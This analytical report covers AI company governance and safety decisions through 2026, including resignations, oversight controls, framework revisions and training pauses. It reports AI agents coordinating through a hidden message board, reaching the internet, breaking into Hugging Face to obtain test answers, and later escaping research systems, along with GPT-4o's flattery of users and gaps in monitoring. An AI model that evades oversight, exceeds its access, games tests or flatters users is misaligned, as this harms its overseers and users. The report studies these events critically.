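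His financial position makes him more believable. He told Mills (2026), in *Scoop*, that he had left two months before any of his Anthropic shares would have vested. He still owned OpenAI equity, but he had criticised that company too. When asked what he had seen, he was more restrained than in his posts. He said he had not seen Anthropic compromise safety to outlast its competitors, but he thought that a company under pressure to race would eventually have to "cut corners". He had been there for only four months. His resignation therefore supports a prediction about the effects of competition, but he did not report that Anthropic had broken any rule.

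Evan Hubinger, who leads a team at Anthropic that looks for ways its alignment methods could fail, publicly agreed with Coxon but stayed at the company. He put the chance that AI kills all humans within a decade above 10 per cent. He wrote that Anthropic was trying its best but that "we do not yet have a plan to solve alignment for superintelligence". Hindustan Times' *Who are Jacob Coxon and Evan Hubinger?* also reports that he considered the risk from present models low and was worried about superintelligence that might emerge when AI systems improve themselves, a qualification that shorter accounts left out.

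Stanciuc (2026), in *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives*, thinks the exchange exposed a trap rather than hypocrisy, because nobody involved believes that one company can stop alone. Joe Benton, whom Hubinger once managed, describes the trap from the inside in *Why I left Anthropic's safety team to hold AI companies accountable* (2026). He had left the team about a week and a half before Coxon resigned, to join METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI systems. He writes that many safety researchers feel they must either leave their work to less conscientious people or stay and risk taking part in enormous harm. He adds that companies could currently face antitrust claims if they agreed to restrain themselves together.

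### Whether the pressure changed a decision

Dissenting staff had their clearest success in gaining more freedom to speak. OpenAI had required departing employees to promise not to criticise it, and those who refused risked losing shares they had already earned. After journalists and former employees exposed the terms in May 2024, the company dropped them and released former staff from most of their promises. Public pressure changed OpenAI's conduct in this case, but the company gave up little and delayed no product.

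The 2026 protests are harder to credit with any decision about a model. On the day the letter appeared, Altman said in a podcast interview that companies might have to slow development, but OpenAI had disclosed its agents' break-in at Hugging Face the week before, which gave him reason enough to say so. Amodei called for a slower pace four days after Coxon resigned, but he had already signed the July letter, and Anthropic had recently announced measures to put safety ahead of speed when the two conflicted. The protests may have affected the timing or wording of these statements. No company has published a decision record showing that it cancelled or delayed anything because its staff objected.

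The effect outside the companies is easier to see. Senator Bernie Sanders publicly agreed with Coxon, and that month he and Representative Greg Casar introduced a bill to suspend AI development until a federal regulator exists. Sanders had called for AI safeguards before, so Coxon may have given the bill publicity without being its cause. Coxon's resignation also prompted Benton to explain his own departure within days, earlier than he had intended.

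Quiet persuasion may have accomplished more than any of this. When a researcher talks a manager out of a reckless experiment, there is no public evidence of it, and the researcher may prefer to keep it private.

### Who speaks and who stays silent

People who leave are freer to speak, and those who leave in alarm have the most reason to, so outsiders hear from a small and unusual group. The Polish broadcaster RMF24, citing the Wall Street Journal, reports in *„Igrają z naszym życiem”. Matematyk bije na alarm ws. sztucznej inteligencji* that Coxon was among the first to leave Anthropic over the risks of AI, while several people had already left OpenAI and other companies for that reason. Anthropic may have given its staff less cause to leave, but it is also younger than OpenAI, and its employees were waiting for a stock market listing.

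Departures also skew the balance of opinion among those who remain. Suppose 70 of a company's 100 safety researchers approve of its conduct and 30 think it reckless. If 20 of those 30 resign, the approval rate rises from 70 per cent to 88 per cent, though the company has changed nothing. Recruitment has a similar effect, because people who distrust a company are less likely to apply.

Those who stay have reasons to be careful in public, such as shares they haven't yet received or loyalty to their colleagues. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith explained his move to Anthropic in an essay, *Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic* (2025), and disclosed that he had shown it to the company's communications staff before publishing it. He said that he spoke only for himself, and there is no sign that anybody censored him, but employees may soften a draft if they know the press office will read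 it. Coxon claimed that senior people express more fear in private than to the press. Hubinger's post shows that at least one team leader could say something alarming and keep his job. Neither case is evidence of how common such fears are, which researchers would need an anonymous survey of current staff to find out.

### Second approval and separate reporting lines

Requiring a second approval prevents anyone from making a sensitive change alone. It works best against one employee or a small group that relies on surprise, as in the Grok cases. Anthropic said in May 2025 that it had introduced such a rule for access to its models' weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. A thief or a departing team would then need an accomplice. The rule also makes commercial sense, so it is weak evidence of Anthropic's commitment to safety.

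xAI already had a review process in May 2025, and somebody got round it, which suggests that the computer system should refuse an unapproved change instead of relying on employees to ask. A second approver can also be too close to the first. If they work in the same team, each may approve the other's changes as a favour. The control does nothing about a bad change that the company itself wants. In July 2025, when Grok praised Hitler, xAI didn't blame an unauthorised employee. It blamed a code update that had left outdated code active for 16 hours.

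Rosenbacke and colleagues would go further and let one objection hold up a decision, as at a rocket launch, where every station must report that it is ready. They compare this with the cord that any worker on a Toyota production line can pull to stop the factory without fear of punishment. Such a rule protects a cautious minority, but it also stops more sound releases as more people gain the power to object. If ten reviewers each independently object by mistake to 2 per cent of sound releases, about 18 per cent of those releases will be stopped. Product teams would soon press for fewer reviewers or more agreeable ones.

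Separate reporting lines protect risk staff from the managers whose work they judge. In the Three Lines Model, which many banks use, the first line is the business that makes the product, the second is the risk staff who support and challenge it, and the third is internal audit. If the head of product sets the safety reviewers' pay, an ambitious product team can pressure the reviewers through their shared boss. Having the reviewers report separately to the board prevents this, and can also restrain a chief executive who doesn't choose the reviewers.

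Rosenbacke and colleagues want a challenger whose pay and promotion don't depend on the decision going through. AI companies would find this difficult because they pay safety staff partly in shares. Even a reviewer who reports to an independent director could lose money if a delay lowers the share price. Paying reviewers in cash would help, but they would then earn less than colleagues whenever the company did well. The best candidates might prefer other jobs. The separation is only partial at OpenAI because the advisers who recommend safeguards are company leaders.

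### Internal audit

Internal auditors check whether the controls that risk staff help to run are working. *Frontier AI developers need an internal audit function* (Schuett, 2023) defines internal audit as a specific team, independent of senior management, that evaluates a company's risk management and reports to the board. Examining its own model is not enough for a company to meet this definition. Anthropic's 2024 review of its own compliance doesn't meet it either, unless the reviewers reported to the board and not to the executives.

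Audit is most useful against a faction that controls what the board knows. An audit team with access to the records could have helped OpenAI's old board in 2023 by testing the allegations against Altman, and its findings might have persuaded the staff that the board had good reason to dismiss him. Auditors can also receive complaints from employees who don't trust their managers. But they can't halt a release, so the faction still gets its way if the board reads a critical report and does nothing.

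Schuett warns that senior managers can capture internal audit, perhaps by influencing its budget or offering auditors attractive jobs in the departments they inspect. Technical ignorance is as serious a problem, since an auditor trained in finance may be unable to tell whether a team chose an easy test. Auditors recruited from the company's own research teams would have the technical knowledge but would be judging their friends.

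Most listed companies have adopted the Three Lines Model, and Schuett cites studies that associate internal audit with stronger controls and better fraud prevention. But well-run companies may simply be more likely to have good auditors, and fraud is easier to recognise than a flawed test for dangerous capabilities. Schuett judged that AI companies did not seem to follow best practice in governing risk, and he presents internal audit as an obvious first step that might not be enough.

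### Oversight of models used only inside

A research group with early access to its company's best model has an advantage over everyone else there, including the people meant to supervise it. *AI Behind Closed Doors* warns that a few people could gain a great deal of power this way without anyone outside noticing. It proposes two bodies, an Internal Deployment Team and an Internal Deployment Overseeing Board, to supervise such use through technical monitoring and human review. Staff would get access in tiers according to need, and the company would document each system's abilities and safeguards before staff used it. Selected employees and government agencies would see those documents.

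These measures would restrain researchers who want to use an untested model to speed up their own work. But the same researchers are the most likely to gain control of the measures, because they know the model best and would be obvious candidates for the oversight team. A board whose members' projects depend on the model would be reluctant to withdraw access to it. Tiered access could even strengthen a faction if its members got the highest level and could deny their critics access.

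Public information about practice is thin and disputed. Nathan Calvin, an advocate of AI regulation, criticised Anthropic because its frontier compliance framework, a weaker companion to its Responsible Scaling Policy, has no binding provisions on internal use. According to thezvi, Amodei replied that the company needed the flexibility. That is reasonable if the risks change faster than the rules can, but it leaves the decision with the people a binding rule would restrain.

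### Protected reporting

An employee who sees a faction break the rules needs someone to report it to and some assurance of keeping their job. In its October 2024 policy, Anthropic promised an anonymous channel to its Responsible Scaling Officer, with a way to reach the board if the complaint concerned that officer. The officer at the time was Jared Kaplan, a co-founder, who had the authority to act on a complaint. But an employee worried about the founders as a group might have hesitated to use the channel.

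Since January 2026, California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) has barred AI companies from punishing certain employees for telling the state attorney general, federal authorities or a responsible manager about a specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk, or about a breach of the act. Large developers must also run an anonymous internal channel for complaints, give the person who complained monthly updates and brief officers and directors every quarter. If a complaint accuses an officer or director, the company must leave that person out of the briefing. A faction of senior managers therefore can't lawfully keep such complaints from the rest of the board.

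The act protects only employees responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents, so a pretraining researcher such as Coxon might not qualify. His complaint would also have been a poor fit for the act, because he thought the whole race was reckless but had seen no rule broken at Anthropic. A company could limit who is protected by giving few people formal responsibility for risk, or it could investigate every complaint and change nothing. Other California laws protect employees who report illegal conduct, but much of what worries safety researchers is legal.

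Companies don't have to publish the complaints, so outsiders can't yet tell whether employees use these channels. From 2027 the attorney general must publish a yearly anonymised summary of the reports that reach the state. The summary will not include complaints that companies settle internally.

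## Safety rules and product decisions under commercial pressure

Employees who ask an AI company to slow down are asking it to give up money. Some critics think a leading company can't keep giving up money for long, because only companies that maximise profit can afford to stay at the frontier. If these critics are right, a leading company will keep its safety rules and make careful product decisions only while doing so costs little.

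### Why a careful company might have to chase profit

The argument starts with a safety-minded company that wants the most advanced models because it can't study their dangers or influence its rivals if its own models are far behind. Training them takes more computing power than a young company can pay for out of its earnings, so it turns to investors and large cloud companies. Those backers have other uses for their money and chips. If Microsoft suspected that a company might spend billions on a model and then, for humanity's sake, decline to sell it, Microsoft would do better to fund a less scrupulous company or build its own model. The careful company therefore has to act as though profit came first, or it loses its computing power and a rival takes its place.

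This account doesn't require anyone to be greedy, so if it is right, appointing better executives wouldn't help. Safety committees and charters could survive for years, but only because they hadn't yet blocked anything commercially valuable.

Anthropic's prospectus supports much of this. By the end of September 2026 the company had signed purchase commitments and leases worth about $895.4 billion, almost all of them for computing, according to Financial Express. National Law Review's *Anthropic's S-1* (2026) adds that this total leaves out another $150 billion to $175 billion that Anthropic may pay under agreements without fixed amounts. Anthropic owes much of the money whether or not it uses the capacity, while many of its customers can leave with little or no notice. The company wrote, "We must grow our customer base and expand revenue rapidly" (quoted in Kahn, 2026, *Anthropic's S-1 makes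 clear it's on the hook for billions in compute*). Early in the year, Dario Amodei said on a podcast that a company that bought computing power for tenfold annual growth and got fivefold growth would go bankrupt.

Anthropic's suppliers can also put pressure on it in more than one way. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic’s IPO filing opens the books* (2026) reports that Amazon, Google and Microsoft rent computing power to Anthropic, resell Claude to their own cloud customers and offer competing models. Sales through their marketplaces made up 48 per cent of Anthropic's revenue in the first half of 2026, up from 11 per cent in 2023. Amazon and Google are also large investors. Google will invest a further $20 billion only if Anthropic meets performance targets, and up to $15 billion more from Amazon is also conditional.

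Anthropic's finances fit the argument less well. By June 2026 it had raised $141.1 billion and held $131.7 billion in cash and short-term investments. thezvi calculates that its operations brought in $3.9 billion more cash than they used in the first half of the year. Investors who already hold shares can't demand their money back because a model is late. If the $895.4 billion fell due evenly over ten years, which it won't, Anthropic would owe about $90 billion a year. Its June holdings would cover roughly a year and a half of that with no revenue.

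The company can therefore afford a delay of a few months, although it may be expensive. Hürriyet Daily News' *Anthropic's record IPO faces some big questions* reports that more than 80 per cent of the company's revenue in the latest quarter came from models less than six months old. Some of those customers would have stayed with an older Claude if the new one had been late, but others would have tried a competitor, and nobody outside the company can say how many.

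Founder control also weakens the argument, because the founders hold a majority of the general shareholder vote and investors can't replace the board for earning too little. But the founders still have to pay Google under contracts they chose to sign. NDTV Profit's *Anthropic S-1 Confronts Doomsday* mentions the company's warning that slow growth could strain its cash and raise the risk of default. A computing contract signed in 2026 may therefore limit what Anthropic can afford to do about safety in 2029 more tightly than any safety framework does. The published accounts don't show whether the trustees considered this effect of the contracts.

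The argument fails because a company can need to earn a great deal without having to maximise profit. Once it has earned enough to pay its suppliers, it can spend the rest on caution, and Anthropic had a good deal to spare in 2026. It will probably have less later, because it expects to pay another $125 billion to $150 billion for chips that arrive between 2028 and 2031.

### What different kinds of revenue reward

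How a company earns its money affects which precautions are expensive. When a consumer pays a flat monthly fee, every message adds to the company's computing costs. The company wants that customer to renew but gains nothing directly from longer conversations. A company that sells advertising does gain from them, because every extra minute is another chance to show an advertisement. Free users bring in nothing until they subscribe or see an advertisement, so the company mainly wants them to come back.

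Business customers mostly pay by the token, a small unit of text that a model reads or writes. Kahn puts these usage-based fees at about 80 per cent of Anthropic's revenue. A business that uses Claude to write software or keep accounts will stop paying if the work is unreliable, which is a reason to make models that follow instructions. But an agent that works alone for six hours uses many more tokens than a chatbot that answers one question, and it saves the customer more labour. Usage fees therefore reward autonomy as well as reliability. Requiring the agent to stop and ask a person for approval makes it safer but reduces the fees the customer pays.

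Anthropic has another commercial reason to give Claude more autonomy. As thezvi reads the prospectus, the core of the business plan is to use Claude to build better versions of Claude, and the company expects to lose to its rivals if it can't. The employees who signed the July letter feared that such automated AI research might advance faster than humans could control it.

Anthropic sells to businesses but still has an incentive to attract consumers. The New Republic's *Anthropic’s Customers Are Also Its Test Subjects* (2026) reports that the company called individual users a "powerful top-of-funnel engine" in a filing, meaning that people who like Claude at home press their employers to buy it. In the same filing, the company conceded that nobody fully understands how regular use affects mental health and cognitive development.

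A few large customers have considerable leverage over Anthropic. Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO prospectus* (2026) reports that the top five provided about 25 per cent of revenue in the first nine months of 2026. That averages 5 per cent each, or around $850 million in the third quarter, when the company made an operating loss of $567 million. Losing one of them could more than double the loss, although Anthropic would save some of the cost of serving it. Los Angeles Times' *Anthropic warns of AI’s ‘existential risk’ to humans in its IPO filing* reports that two customers without long-term contracts accounted for nearly a quarter of revenue in 2025, so concentration has eased since then.

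Google DeepMind and Meta can draw on a parent's advertising profits, so releasing a model late doesn't threaten their survival. Hürriyet Daily News points out that Anthropic has no such business. Those profits allow restraint but don't give a company a reason to choose it, and a parent can just as easily use them to sell AI below cost and win customers from companies that need the revenue.

Anthropic told investors in a filing that its safety precautions "could slow our capability gains relative to competitors that do not adopt similar constraints", and Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* notes that the company also warned of lost revenue. Lawyers draft such warnings to protect a company from lawsuits and name every risk they can think of, so the warning isn't evidence that Anthropic has given up much for safety. thezvi thinks the filing understates how much Anthropic would give up, because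 the company wanted to sound as normal as possible to investors. That would mean the market affects what Anthropic is willing to say, if not yet what it does.

### Anthropic drops its promise to pause alone

Anthropic and OpenAI have both rewritten their safety frameworks to take account of less careful rivals.

| Company and subject | Earlier terms | Later terms |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic: pausing | 2023: pause training or delay release whenever safeguards fall behind capabilities | 2026: adopt stronger future safeguards only if rivals do, or if Anthropic has a clear lead |
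| Anthropic: reckless rivals | 2023: loosen the rules only in an extreme emergency, such as a rogue state close to causing a global disaster | 2024: may lower safeguards if a rival passes a danger threshold without equivalent ones |
| OpenAI: reckless rivals | 2023: no exception | 2025: may lower safeguards if a rival releases a dangerous model without comparable ones |

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy of September 2023 made an exception for reckless rivals only in an emergency. The October 2024 version allowed Anthropic to lower its safeguards if another developer passed, or was about to pass, a threshold without equivalent protection. Anthropic reasoned that its own contribution to the danger would then be small. It promised in that case to acknowledge the overall risk and to press the US government to regulate. By late 2024, the pledge to pause unilaterally was weaker than most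 accounts of its removal suggest.

Version 3.0 of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, which took effect on 24 February 2026, separates what Anthropic will do regardless of its rivals from what it thinks the whole industry should do. It also introduced regular Risk Reports on the company's models and a Frontier Safety Roadmap, which sets public goals that the company grades itself on. Missing one of these goals doesn't oblige Anthropic to stop anything.

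One of Anthropic's reasons was that pausing alone would let less careful developers take the lead. It also said that testing had left it unsure whether some models had crossed a threshold, that governments had not passed the rules it had hoped its example would encourage, and that no company could probably meet the old policy's strictest security levels without government help.

Some critics accepted part of this. Chris Painter of METR, the evaluation organisation, told TIME that the change showed how far methods for assessing and reducing risk had fallen behind the models. Others considered the change a broken promise. Nathan Calvin included the loss of the unilateral commitments in a list of complaints that thezvi reproduced, and Amodei replied by listing choices that had cost the company money or slowed it down.

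Anthropic could have made the same argument about less careful developers in September 2023, when OpenAI was already ahead. The biggest change since then was in how much Anthropic stood to lose by keeping its promise. Its revenue rose from $41 million in 2023 to $4.59 billion in 2025, and by early 2026 its models were close enough to the higher thresholds that the promise might soon have applied. Withdrawing a promise as the potential losses grow is consistent with the incentives claim, but an honest company might do the same if it had expected rivals and governments to follow and had learned that they wouldn't. Anthropic's later behaviour could help distinguish the two explanations, because an honest company should restore the promise, or something like it, once its rivals accept the same terms.

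Under Anthropic's old policy, any amendment needed the board's approval, and the board had to consult the trust first. No trustee or director objected to the change in public, and the company didn't announce that directors chosen by the trust formed a majority until seven weeks after the change. Perhaps the trustees agreed that pausing alone was futile, but if they disagreed, the policy gave them only a right to be consulted.

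The new policy may make the Risk Reports franker, because the company can now admit a danger without triggering an automatic pause. Readers would then get better information about the risks, but the company is also freer to take them.

### OpenAI's clause on rivals' releases

OpenAI's first Preparedness Framework, in December 2023, allowed the company to release a model only if its risk was "medium" or lower after safeguards. The April 2025 version added a clause that lets OpenAI lower its own requirements if another developer releases a highly capable system without comparable protection. To do so, OpenAI must confirm that the danger has actually changed, announce the adjustment, judge that overall risk won't rise meaningfully, and stay more protective than the other developer.

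The reasoning behind the clause in OpenAI's framework is that a safeguard does little good if the people it would stop can use another company's model. That holds for misuse, because someone who wants help with a biological weapon needs only one model that will provide it, and a second adds little danger. It holds much less well when the danger comes from the model itself. If each of two companies independently runs a 5 per cent risk of losing control of a system, the chance that at least one does so is 9.75 per cent, so the second company adds nearly as much risk as the first. The framework covers AI self-improvement as well as weapons and cyberattacks, and the clause applies to all three in the same way.

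The condition about rivals may also be easy to meet. Hürriyet Daily News cites an estimate by Epoch AI, a research institute, that models anyone can download trail closed ones by about four months on average. Makers of downloadable models can't monitor users or withdraw access. So a model with weaker protection is likely to reach a dangerous capability within months of the first closed model, and OpenAI could then argue that the clause applies.

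OpenAI's other conditions offer some protection. A public announcement would give employees, journalists and regulators a chance to object, which they would not have if OpenAI quietly changed its testing. But OpenAI decides whether the conditions are met. Coggins and colleagues (2025) analysed what the framework requires, permits and forbids, and concluded that it guaranteed no particular reduction in risk and let the chief executive release even very dangerous models. Staying "more protective" than the least careful developer is also a low standard, because it falls whenever that developer lowers its safeguards.

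In the theory of repeated competition, a promise that depends on what rivals do can support restraint if it leads them to expect a reward for caution. Anthropic's new policy does this to a small extent by offering stronger safeguards if others adopt them. OpenAI's clause covers only how it would respond to rivals' carelessness. In the one prominent case so far, OpenAI responded to Astra's abilities by adding safeguards.

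### The flattering version of GPT-4o

Neither framework covered the best-documented product mistake of the period. On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then the main model behind ChatGPT. Users soon noticed that it praised almost anything, including bad ideas. It also encouraged anger and impulsive decisions. OpenAI began withdrawing the update on 28 April.

OpenAI's account, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (May 2025), is unusually candid. Sycophancy is a model's tendency to tell users what they want to hear. Engineers train a model to give answers that score higher on certain measures, called reward signals. For this update, OpenAI had added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. People tend to approve of answers that agree with them. OpenAI thought the new signal, together with other changes, had weakened the main signal, which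 had been limiting sycophancy.

Before the release, the new version did well in the standard tests and in an A/B test, in which OpenAI gave it to a small share of users and compared their reactions with everybody else's. Some expert testers said that the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off, but OpenAI had no test that measured sycophancy, and it trusted the numbers over the testers' impressions. The company wrote that this "was the wrong call" and promised to treat behaviour problems as reasons to block a release even when it couldn't measure them precisely.

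In November 2025, Kashmir Hill and Jennifer Valentino-DeVries of the New York Times reported that the version had done well in testing partly because people who used it were more likely to come back each day, and that the team responsible for the model's manner had warned against it. They also reported that by October 2025 the head of ChatGPT had told staff that the company faced its greatest competitive pressure yet and that the newer, safer model wasn't connecting with users. He set a target of 5 per cent more daily users by the end of the year.

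OpenAI had chosen a measure of success that was convenient and related to growth but did not detect flattery, and it gave that measure more weight than its experts' judgement. No executive is known to have decided that flattery was worth the harm. A charity with a popular chatbot could have made the same mistake, since it would also want to know what users liked. The commercial influence is clearer in OpenAI's later target for daily users, which it set after it knew the harm that pursuing users' approval could do.

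The speed of the withdrawal is weak evidence of restraint, because OpenAI had the previous version ready, the flattery had become a public joke, and going back for a few weeks did the company little harm. Its conduct in August 2025 is more informative. OpenAI replaced GPT-4o with GPT-5, which it had trained to flatter less, and many users complained that they had lost a friend. The company restored GPT-4o for paying subscribers within days and kept it in ChatGPT until February 2026. OpenAI had accepted some unpopularity to make its main model safer, but it then sold access to the older model to the users most attached to it.

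Advertising strengthens the incentive to keep people talking to a chatbot. In February 2026, OpenAI began testing advertisements for American users of ChatGPT's free and cheapest paid versions. It promised that advertisers wouldn't influence the answers and said it didn't optimise ChatGPT for time spent. Zoë Hitzig, a researcher, resigned as the test began and argued in the New York Times that the advertising business would push the company to break its own rules. This was a prediction, and there is no public evidence yet that advertising has changed how the model behaves.

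That same month Anthropic promised to keep advertisements out of Claude. About four-fifths of its revenue came from usage fees, so it gave up far less than OpenAI would have. The promise is therefore stronger evidence about Anthropic's customers than about its values.

### When safety sells

Amodei believes that safety and profit often do not conflict. Semafor's *Anthropic reportedly preparing for IPO* (2025) reports his view that businesses want models they can understand and control, and that these models would also help to avoid disaster. He extends this into a "race to the top", in which a careful company attracts recruits and customers and its rivals have to copy it. Mowshowitz discusses this idea in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (2026).

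Anthropic's sales are consistent with this. By September 2026, more than 11,900 customers had each brought in at least $100,000 over the previous year, up from about 950 a year earlier. Businesses also pay a premium for Claude. On Vercel, a platform that sends developers' requests to many models, freely downloadable models handled more than half of the text in August 2026, but Anthropic received nearly two-thirds of the spending. Those customers evidently wanted something cheaper models didn't offer.

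It is harder to show that customers wanted safety. Claude was also very good at writing code, and thezvi attributes Anthropic's slower growth in the third quarter mainly to a period when its models compared less well with OpenAI's. Customers who had chosen Claude for its safety would have had little reason to buy less during that period. Futurum Group, the consultancy that published *Will Anthropic's Draft S-1 Ignite a New Phase*, surveyed 820 people who choose AI systems for their organisations. Their leading measures of success were productivity (55 per cent) and lower costs (51 per cent). Futurum also thinks buyers care increasingly about reliability and security, but it advises companies in this market, and neither word necessarily covers harm to outsiders.

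Markets reward precautions that protect buyers from harm they would notice. If a coding agent deletes a customer's database, the customer notices at once, bears the loss and buys from another company, so Anthropic and its rivals have a strong commercial reason to prevent it.

Flattery is a hard flaw for users to see. GPT-4o's flattery harmed its users, but many of them enjoyed it and asked for the model back. A flaw that makes a model behave well only during tests would be harder still to see, because even an expert buyer couldn't find it by trying the product.

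With cyberattacks, the buyer may see the harm and not care. Someone who uses a model to break into a hospital's computers wants the attack to work. An honest customer gains little from safeguards that protect the hospital, and may even lose if those safeguards also block legitimate security work. Refusing a customer on principle can also put off others. *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction* (Nolan, 2026) reports that Anthropic warned its dispute with the Pentagon over surveillance and autonomous weapons could lead businesses to delay purchases or demand extra contractual protection.

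Liability can make a company pay for harm to outsiders, but only up to what the company is worth. Suppose a model has a one in 1,000 chance of causing $10 trillion of damage. The expected harm is $10 billion. A company worth $1.3 trillion, about what investors expected Anthropic to be worth before its listing, can lose only that much, so its own expected loss is $1.3 billion. A $3 billion safeguard that removed the danger would cost less than the harm it was expected to prevent, but more than the company itself expected to lose. Insurance wouldn't close the gap either. Anthropic told investors that the whole insurance industry might lack the capacity to cover a catastrophic AI incident.

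Competitors' mistakes can also harm an AI company. Boston 25 News' *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include blowback from runaway AI* quotes Anthropic's warning that a serious incident at any leading developer could bring public anger and sweeping regulation on all of them. Anthropic can't remove that risk by persuading more customers to choose Claude. It therefore has a commercial reason to want laws that force its rivals to be careful, but a weaker one to be much more careful than they are until such laws pass.

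## Pauses, refusals and withheld releases in 2026

In 2026 OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta each held back something they could have built or sold. These decisions are the best evidence so far that AI companies can restrain themselves, although most followed a public failure or came while regulators were watching.

| Decision | Who explained it in public | What prompted it | How long it lasted |
|---|---|---|---|
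| OpenAI's first training pause | The company | The break-in at Hugging Face | Two weeks, and until 28 August for the largest run |
| OpenAI's second training pause | The company | A research model reached the internet in September | 11 days |
| OpenAI withholds GPT-6.1 Astra | Saachi Jain, head of safety systems | The company's own tests | Open-ended |
| OpenAI postpones its listing | Sam Altman | Safety work, by his account | Until 2027 at the earliest |
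| Anthropic refuses the Pentagon's terms | Dario Amodei | A demand to allow any lawful use | Unresolved in June 2026 |
| Anthropic pauses some training | The company | Most likely its own agents' break-ins | Several weeks |
| Meta delays a Muse model | Mark Zuckerberg | Safety and security concerns | Unclear |

### The break-in at Hugging Face

The incident began in training runs for research models that OpenAI didn't plan to release. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes how, in May, AI agents that were supposed to work separately began leaving messages for one another on a shared internal service, then used it to reach the internet. An internal team noticed the messages and the internet access in late May, but the activity continued through June.

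On 4 July the agents' heavy use took the service offline. Security staff opened an incident the next day, closed one route, removed exposed credentials and rebuilt the service, which incidentally erased the message board. Testing then resumed. The leaders handling the incident didn't know the message board existed or understand what the agents' messages meant, although colleagues had seen signs of both about five weeks earlier.

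By 8 July the agents had a new message board and were online again. Over the next few days they broke into Hugging Face, looking for answers to a cybersecurity test they were taking. Hugging Face disclosed an intrusion on 16 July. OpenAI's alarm went off on 19 July, and the next day its staff traced the intrusion to the company's agents.

The people who saw the early signs didn't grasp their importance, and those who could have stopped the tests didn't know about them. No executive is known to have overruled a warning. OpenAI admits that some of the signs should have triggered an earlier response. It has since promised clearer rules on when to escalate a concern and who can stop a run or approve restarting it, so the old rules were presumably unclear on these points. The SSC's veto over releases was little use because nobody was proposing to release the main model involved.

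OpenAI already had software that might have prevented the break-in. It scanned models' written reasoning for signs of misbehaviour, and OpenAI used it on many training runs and most internal coding work, but not on these tests. OpenAI later ran the current version on the records and concluded that the software would have alerted the security team more than a day before the agents got into Hugging Face. The tests also lacked the safeguards that OpenAI gives its customers. In a later experiment, adding ChatGPT's usual instructions and controls made a model over 100 times less likely to attack the surrounding systems.

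Commercial pressure may help explain the gap in monitoring. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) estimates that its expanded monitoring uses about 20 per cent as much computing power as the monitored models. A company that needs every chip for research and customers has a reason to monitor only the work it considers most dangerous. However, a university with too few chips might do the same, and OpenAI says it had judged other work to be riskier. The company found the resources once its priorities changed. According to TheWrap, Greg Brockman said in November that OpenAI had moved a quarter of its production engineers to security work around August.

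### Two training pauses

OpenAI first responded by stopping its most capable models from running in research systems where they could execute code or use tools that might reach the internet. It soon let some of this work resume in a more secure way. It also paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for release. In this stage of training, a model attempts practice tasks and is rewarded for success, and the agents had learned some of their bad habits there.

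The largest planned run stayed on hold until 28 August, when OpenAI restarted it under new security requirements. Smaller training runs, other research and work on customer products had continued, according to Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026). The pause therefore delayed future models without interrupting sales of existing ones.

A separate delay began on 7 August, after OpenAI's tests suggested that its Astra model might meet the company's Critical threshold for cybersecurity. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reports that OpenAI slowed the model's development until it had the right safeguards, as its Preparedness Framework required. This is the clearest case in 2026 of a company's own measurements triggering a written rule. But the break-in, in which Astra played no part, had happened less than a month earlier,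 and ignoring the rule then would have been very hard to defend.

The second pause began in September, when OpenAI stopped reinforcement learning and internal use of its most advanced models after a research model used a configuration error to gain limited internet access. NPR's *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns, as industry faces pressure* (2026) links the pause to the company's disclosure that agents had exceeded their instructions, including by accessing government websites. The disclosure and the new escape may both have contributed, since they came close together.

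OpenAI promised to resume training only when it was confident it had additional safeguards. It then had teams of AI agents try to escape from its research systems, and they succeeded. Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI Resumes Advanced AI Training Following Security Strengthenings* quotes the company's admission that agents had found unknown software flaws, moved between systems and reached the live internet. OpenAI fixed the weaknesses, barred internet access and resumed training on 1 October, 11 days after the pause began.

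The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports that the company announced the restart on 23 October. If OpenAI hadn't disclosed the restart earlier, the public could have believed for three weeks that training was still paused. OpenAI itself judged that the safeguards were good enough, and nobody outside the company had to approve the restart.

### A withheld model and a postponed listing

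On 28 September OpenAI confirmed that it was holding back GPT-6.1 Astra, the successor to the model it had released earlier that month. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, told reporters that the new version "didn't quite meet the bar". It was more persistent at finishing tasks, but the company had to weigh that against unauthorised behaviour. Customers want persistence from an agent that works alone for hours, but it had also been a cause of the break-in, because agents stuck on tests with no known solution kept trying riskier methods.

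OpenAI gave up more by withholding this model than it usually does for safety. It lost sales of a nearly finished product that, as far as the public knows, had harmed nobody. The loss was limited, though, because customers who wanted something new from OpenAI could already buy GPT-6 Sol or GPT-6 Luna. Israel National News' *OpenAI scraps new AI model release over safety standards* notes that the company had released both models the week before, and that a spokesperson promised more soon.

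The timing also suited OpenAI. Its annual developer conference and a White House meeting on AI were both due the next day, and withholding a model could help its image at both. But the Wall Street Journal broke the story and OpenAI confirmed it afterwards, so the company may not have planned the publicity.

The postponed listing is much weaker evidence. Altman told Fortune in an interview published on 12 September that OpenAI would not go public in 2026. Bloomberg's *OpenAI’s Altman Says No IPO in 2026, Firm to Prioritize Safety* (2026) reports that he called it "unacceptable" to run around a one-in-ten risk of AI killing everyone before 2030. He considered 2026 an "ill-advised moment" to sell shares and said the company had work to do on safety.

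OpenAI had been considering a 2027 listing for months. When it announced its confidential filing in June, it warned that a listing might "be a while". Business Today's *Sam Altman rules out OpenAI IPO as AI safety fears mount* (2026) adds that the New York Times reported the possible delay that month, after a sharp fall in SpaceX's shares. In August the chief financial officer, Sarah Friar, told staff that OpenAI "will be a public company in 2027", though she left room for an earlier date. Financial Express' *Sam Altman calls 2026 an ‘ill-advised moment’ for OpenAI IPO, eyes 2027* (2026) also quotes her saying that the $122 billion OpenAI raised in March gave it flexibility.

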